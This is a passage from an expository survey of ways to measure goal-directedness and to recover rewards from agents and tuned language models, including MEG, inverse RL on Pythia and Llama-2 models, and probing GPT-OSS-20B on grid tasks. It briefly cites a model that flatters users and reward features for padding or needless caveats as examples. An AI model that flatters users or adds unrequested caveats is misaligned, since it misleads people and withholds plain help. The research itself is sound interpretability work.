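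The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device only because the comparison has no third option. A model that gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than both families. The comparison also depends on which devices the analyst includes. A lookup table with an entry for every square could reproduce the direct route to the balloon, but it would have to learn each entry separately, while a goal predicts all the moves at once. The agent family would therefore win even if the system were a table that copied a planner. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

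MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a scale. For a given reward, they find the softmax policy π_β that best predicts the behaviour, with the noise level free to vary, and compare it with uniform guessing among the |A| available actions:

MEG = max_β E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a model based on a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse has to go left or right for cheese and chooses correctly 80% of the time. The best model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, and guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make its score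 negative. If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of rewards.

The score depends heavily on that class. Adapted to the machine and averaged over the log, the measure gives the operator 0.17 per decision if the reward can be any table r(s, a), but less than 0.001 if the reward can depend only on whether the machine is good or worn. Since an unrestricted table always fits, the first score only measures how far the choices are from random. MacDermott and colleagues warn that with a rich enough class of rewards, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this trivial result by leaving actions out of the reward, which for this operator would also leave out the value of running the machine. A low score may mean that the analyst measured the wrong variables.

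The experiments used a grid with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell towards zero as the policy became more random. Widening the target area also lowered the score for the true reward, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. The score with an unknown reward stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares alone, although the true reward covered the whole area. The highest-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for.

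Computing the score requires running policies in the environment, which isn't possible with a log alone. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment.

Xu and Rivera use a likelihood ratio instead in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They choose two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A policy's score is its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. The simplest generator picks uniformly from all policies. A lookup table gets the same score as the planner it copies, since the ratio depends only on the policy.

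None of this is designed to measure competence. An agent can fail because it isn't trying or because the task is too hard. Arghal and colleagues report that a measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and colleagues (2025) takes the agent's capabilities into account, and that by this measure the goal-directedness of language models is distinct from their performance.

### Rewards recovered from language models

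Nobody knows a worm's or a bus manager's true reward, but researchers can train a language model on a reward of their choosing and then try to recover it from the model's output. The usual training method starts from an existing model π₀ and maximises a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If training fully succeeds, the tuned model π_E satisfies

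R = β log( π_E / π₀ ) + a constant for each prompt.

This has the same form as Todorov's agents that pay to change the odds, with the original model as the passive dynamics.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then fitted a linear reward by a margin method, using the model's internal representation of each text as features. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the original tuning had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

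These figures measure agreement with human toxicity labels, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. The fitting procedure also contrasted toxic with non-toxic examples, so it may have produced a general toxicity detector. The failure after bad tuning shows that the model's output also affected the result. As expected, the reward wasn't unique. Of 60 versions saved during fitting, eight classified similarly well but differed in size and emphasis, with some mainly rewarding harmless text and others mainly penalising toxic text.

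In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared recovered rewards with the ones used in training. They tuned Llama-2-7B (2023) separately on five known reward models. For each prompt, they collected one response from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained a network to score the tuned model's response highest.

| Comparison with the training reward | Range over the five reward models |
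|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.81–0.89 |
| Same preference between two responses | 83.8–87.8% |
| Overlap between the two top tenths of responses | 88.9–93.2% |

Beigi and colleagues also used each recovered reward to retrain the original model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model's responses to the tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a comparison of methods, the original model scored 2.15 on the training reward, the tuned model 4.55 and the retrained model 4.41. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same contrast without building a separate reward model, reached 4.52. Reproducing the behaviour therefore didn't require an explicit reward, and Beigi and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that people can inspect it.

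These results are good evidence about training but much weaker evidence of intent, because the log ratio exists for any two models that can produce the same texts, whatever made them differ. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) demonstrates this with models trained only to imitate expert responses, without any reward. It proves that, under standard assumptions, this kind of training is equivalent to a form of IRL, and it extracts a reward for each word or word fragment from the finished model. A recovered reward can therefore summarise what the tuning changed without being something the model pursues.

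The reward also depends on the baseline. If the original model already flattered its users and tuning didn't change this, the ratio gives flattery no reward, however strongly the tuned model tends to flatter. Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward down into readable features, such as padding or needless caveats, by analysing the network they trained to score responses. These features can help detect faults in the language model's output, but finding them in the scoring network doesn't show that the language model contains them.

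### Looking for the goal inside

Evidence that a fitted reward corresponds to something inside the agent has to come from the agent itself. The worm study found a little evidence of this kind, because part of the inferred strategy disappeared in worms without the neurons that sense temperature change. Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

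It mostly behaved as one would expect of an agent with that goal. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids, and rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its path, it fetched the key and got through every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A reward fitted to those runs would probably give keys a positive weight. Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned this habit in training, because keys usually help players progress in games.

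They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the map from the model's internal activations. The best probe identified about three quarters of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58% on average were right on the map the probe read. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of purpose. The share was 88% on grids with few obstacles and 37% in mazes. Chance may explain part of that gap, because an open grid often has two optimal moves and a maze usually has one.

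A probe can read information that the model never uses, so the researchers also replaced the model's activations with those from a version of the map in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activations of a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations of every layer at once, either at the map or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the map comes close to showing the model a different map. The experiment therefore found information about the goal inside the model, but didn't isolate a representation of the goal that drives its moves.
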